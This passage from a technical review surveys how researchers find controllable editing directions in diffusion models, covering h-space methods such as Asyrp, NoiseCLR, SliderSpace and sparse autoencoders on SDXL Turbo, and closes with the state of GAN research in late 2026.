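A user who wants to control a particular factor can specify it in advance. *ContraCLIP* trains each path to match a pair of contrasting sentences, and Kulkarni and colleagues' concept editor for StyleGAN2 (2025) starts from a list of named attributes. Both methods reintroduce weak supervision. The purely unsupervised methods remain in the literature mainly as reference points. For example, the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) presents GANSpace as a way to gain control and variety from an existing model.

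Even a supervised search cannot find a simple control if the generator does not have one. Wu and colleagues searched the style channels using 1,000 examples of each of 26 attributes and found a single-channel control for 16 of them. The other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", were typically entangled with other attributes.

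## The same search in diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, the program mixes a photograph $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when $t$ is small and close to 0 at the last step, $T$, where almost nothing of the photograph remains. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at $T$ and works backward, removing some of the predicted noise at each step. This can take anywhere from one to a thousand steps. The early steps determine the layout, and the later ones add fine detail.

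A diffusion model has no short code like a GAN's. StyleGAN turns 512 numbers into a portrait in one pass. A diffusion model for 256×256 colour images starts from 196,608 random numbers, the same number as in the finished image, and every step produces another noisy image of the same size. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) describes this as a separate latent space for every step. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) notes that the noise space is not low-dimensional, unlike the latent spaces of GANs and VAEs.

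One remedy is to add a code, as *Diffusion Autoencoders Toward a Meaningful and Decodable Representation* (Preechakul, 2022) does with an encoder that summarises each image in a compact vector. This vector guides the removal of noise. A second diffusion model learns the distribution of these vectors, so the system can also generate new images. But the system has to be trained from scratch, so this method cannot add controls to an existing model.

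### Directions in h-space

In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) instead looked for controls inside a trained U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture through a series of layers and then enlarges it again. They edited the features at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, and called the space of these features h-space.

Their method, Asyrp, depends on how a step uses the predicted noise $\epsilon_t$. In the deterministic version of the process, each step combines an estimate of the finished image, $P_t$, with a term that puts some of the noise back:

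$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose $\alpha_t = 0.50$ and $\alpha_{t-1} = 0.51$. Raising the predicted noise by 1 lowers the first term by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, so the two changes nearly cancel and the picture hardly changes. Asyrp therefore uses the edited prediction only in $P_t$ and keeps the original in the second term. Kwon and colleagues prove this near-cancellation only for a single step. Small shifts in the same direction can still add up over many steps, and later methods edit images by shifting the whole prediction.

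In the examples that Kwon and colleagues show, h-space behaves much like the latent space of a GAN. The same shift adds a smile to different faces, a larger shift gives a bigger smile, and shifts for different attributes can be combined. One averaged shift works across all the edited steps. In a survey of 80 people, participants preferred Asyrp's ordinary face edits to those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit, in 95% of answers. They preferred Asyrp in 77% of answers for churches and 63% for changes to styles or identities absent from the training photographs.

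Finding these directions required supervision from text, however. For each one, a user supplies two phrases, such as "face" and "smiling face", and training makes the change in the image match the change in the text, as measured by CLIP.

In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) searched h-space without such phrases. They computed its principal components, as GANSpace does for the codes of a GAN. The code is much larger here because it includes 512×8×8 = 32,768 numbers from every step, or about 1.6 million for 50 steps. They also looked for directions specific to one image, using the Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each output of a network responds to each input. Results were weaker on churches and bedrooms than on faces.

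Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used h-space to find edits to the noisy picture itself. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the mapping from the noisy picture to the bottleneck features. Their directions $v_i$ satisfy

$$J v_i = \sigma_i u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the resulting change in h-space, scaled to length 1, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The directions are perpendicular to one another and ranked by strength, as in SeFa. But SeFa's directions hold for every image, while these do not, because the mapping to h-space is nonlinear and $J$ differs for every image and step.

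The program edits the picture at only one step. In Park and colleagues' examples, edits at step $T$ changed age or species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed expression or the colour of a nose. Directions from one image transferred well to others at $T$ but poorly at $0.6T$, when the images had already diverged. Some directions were entangled. For example, adding a beard to a woman's face also turned her into a man. Park and colleagues attribute this to how few bearded women appear in the training photographs.

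### Predicting the change, with a discriminator added

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted Voynov and Babenko's method. Their method generates two images from the same noise, one with a random shift in h-space, and a reconstructor again predicts the shift.

Zhang and colleagues had to replace two parts of the GAN method. Voynov and Babenko kept codes in a realistic range by fixing the length of each direction, but the distribution of features in h-space is unknown. Without a safeguard, training on digits turned every image into the same meaningless pattern, which made the shift easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a discriminator that compares shifted and unshifted images. They also had to pass gradients back through 20 or 40 denoising steps. To save memory, they stored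 only the image at each step and recomputed the rest when needed.

Sixteen people with a background in computer vision judged the directions. The table gives the reconstructor's accuracy and the share of directions they found interpretable, along with Voynov and Babenko's results for GANs.

| Images | Diffusion: accuracy | Interpretable | GAN: accuracy | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
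| Anime faces | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Dogs | 0.87 | 0.31 | – | – |

The interpretability scores are similar, although different people judged them and the celebrity faces were 128×128 for the diffusion model and 1024×1024 for the GAN. In the diffusion models, too, easily recognised directions did not always have a clear meaning. Accuracy was highest on celebrity faces, where interpretability was lowest. Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for more directions than the number of factors they expected to find, and many of the directions combined factors, such as the thickness and width of a digit. The shifts barely affected image quality, with FID on celebrity faces rising from 15.79 to 16.70.

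Later work disagrees about how stable h-space is. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) reports that features sampled directly from it are noisy and inconsistent across steps, even if a carefully trained direction is not. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) finds that features of different artists' work stay in separate clusters at all four noise levels it tests, and uses them to guide style. Asyrp is still used as a baseline for face editing, for example in *CASL* (2026).

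### Controls learned from text-to-image models

Stable Diffusion, SDXL and similar models generate an image from a written prompt. They learn from photographs paired with captions, which is weak supervision by the test used for FineGAN's bounding boxes, because each caption describes an individual image. A search in such a model may use no labels of its own, but the model has already learned which changes people put into words, much as BigGAN had learned from class labels before Voynov and Babenko's search. A label-free search in a diffusion model trained only on face photographs is unsupervised in the sense used for GANs.

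Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, took the contrastive loss of LatentCLR to Stable Diffusion. Their method needs about 100 unlabelled images of one kind, such as faces. It learns vectors $d_1, \dots, d_K$ that the network receives in place of a prompt. The effect of a vector is the difference it makes to the predicted noise:

$$\Delta\epsilon_k = \epsilon(x_t, d_k) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing),$$

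where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt. The loss compares these effects as LatentCLR's compares changes in a GAN's features. To edit a picture, the program adds a multiple of $\Delta\epsilon_k$ to the prediction at a chosen range of steps. Most edits start halfway through, but adding glasses requires earlier steps. Choosing the steps thus takes the place of choosing layers in GANSpace.

Learning 100 directions for faces took about seven hours. When the method learned only ten directions, it found broad changes such as age and race, which were slightly more entangled. Voynov and Babenko had seen a similar effect in BigGAN. Training on ten images gave coarser edits than training on 100, and using 1,000 had no clear benefit over 100.

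Fifty people rated edits from 1 to 5. NoiseCLR averaged 2.65 for quality and 3.05 for disentanglement. These averages were higher than the best scores among four other diffusion methods (2.19 and 2.73) but only around the middle of the scale. CLIP measurements also showed side effects. The "child" direction raised the "child" score by 32.8 points but lowered the "Indian" score by 37.7, which Dalva and Yanardag attribute to biases in Stable Diffusion. They compared NoiseCLR with GANSpace, SeFa and LatentCLR only in selected pictures.

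They also state that NoiseCLR consistently changes images less than its rivals, as measured by LPIPS. Their scores support this for moustache, gender and race in the main comparison, but not for age, where NoiseCLR scored 0.17 and two rivals scored 0.10 and 0.11. A low LPIPS can also mean an edit did very little.

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, went back to principal components, but computed them outside the generator:

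1. Generate about 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "picture of a monster".
2. Describe each image by its CLIP features and compute their principal components $v_i$.
3. For each component, train a small adapter that changes the generator's weights.

The loss for an adapter is $1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)$, where $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change the adapter causes in the CLIP features and $v_i$ is a principal component. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the loss is 0.5. Kwon and colleagues used the same form of loss, but with the difference between two phrases instead of a principal component.

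Each adapter adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a 1,000×1,000 matrix, the adapter needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The user scales the adapter up or down like a slider. Finding 64 sliders took under two hours on one processor. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named them from example images.

People compared grids of images, each image made with three random sliders, against grids from other methods. The first three rows of the table cover general subjects and the last three artistic styles. SDXL-DMD is the fast version of SDXL that the sliders control.

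| Compared with | SliderSpace more diverse | SliderSpace more useful |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% |
| SDXL-DMD with a language model's help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% |
| Prompts naming real artists | 54% | 63% |
| Prompts from a language model | 73% | 67% |
| Generic prompts | 87% | 88% |

The sliders also restored variety that SDXL-DMD had lost. Across 30,000 captions, they lowered its FID from 15.52 to 12.12, close to SDXL's 11.72. These results show that the sliders produce varied and useful pictures, but not that each slider changes only one factor. Gandikota and colleagues make the components perpendicular so that sliders have distinct effects, but perpendicular components can still mix factors, as GANSpace's did. CLIP's biases also influence which differences count as large.

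### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis can find at most as many directions as a feature vector has numbers. A sparse autoencoder can learn many more, on the assumption that only a few are active at once. It approximates each feature vector $h$ by a sum

$$h \approx \sum_{\rho} s_\rho f_\rho,$$

in which most of the coefficients $s_\rho$ are zero. The vectors $f_\rho$ are the learned features, and they need not be perpendicular. Researchers first used the technique widely on language models.

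Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, which can generate an image in one step. They ran 1.5 million prompts and recorded how each of four network blocks changed the activations at every position in a 16×16 grid. This gave 384 million vectors per block, each with 1,280 numbers. Their best autoencoders learned 5,120 features per block and used 160 of them for each vector.

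A user can paint a region of the picture and add a feature there during generation. One block mainly affected composition, another details and a third style. This division resembles StyleGAN's coarse, middle and fine layers. The features also worked in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL without further training.

To test control, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and slightly different prompts, such as a pig and a bunny with big eyes. They moved features from the pig into the bunny, then measured how much the picture changed and how well it matched the pig prompt. The test covered nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 hand-checked examples of each. Moving sparse features allowed finer adjustments than copying individual neurons or whole feature vectors. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applied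 sparse autoencoders to Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where the features change the description before image generation begins.

An interpretable feature may still be a poor control, much as an encoder can detect a factor that the generator cannot set separately. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in diffusion transformers, a newer design without a U-Net. Their method finds features that match a written description, then adds each one to part of an image at several strengths. Choosing features contrastively produced stronger changes inside that region but did not consistently preserve the rest of the image better.

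### Where GANs stand in late 2026

Gandikota and colleagues write that diffusion models have largely superseded GANs in conditional image synthesis. One reason, according to Surkov and colleagues, is that diffusion models train stably, which makes them easier to scale to huge collections of captioned images. GANs generate an image in a single pass, but fast diffusion models such as SDXL Turbo have narrowed that advantage. SDXL Turbo's training method, adversarial diffusion distillation, includes a discriminator, as GAN training does.

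Work on GANs has continued. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) introduced R3GAN, which trains with a loss that compares real and generated images in pairs instead of scoring each separately. With penalties on the discriminator's gradients, training provably converges if it starts close enough to a solution. This stability made many of the usual training tricks unnecessary, and R3GAN's results were competitive with the best models of similar size. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate images of embryos from limited data.

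R3GAN's stated contributions are stability, a modern architecture and simplicity, and don't include controllable codes. Recent work on control often uses older generators. For example, Kulkarni and colleagues used StyleGAN2 in 2025. *CoFi-UCGen* (2026) is a partial exception because it tested the codes of a new GAN, but only on 64×64 images.
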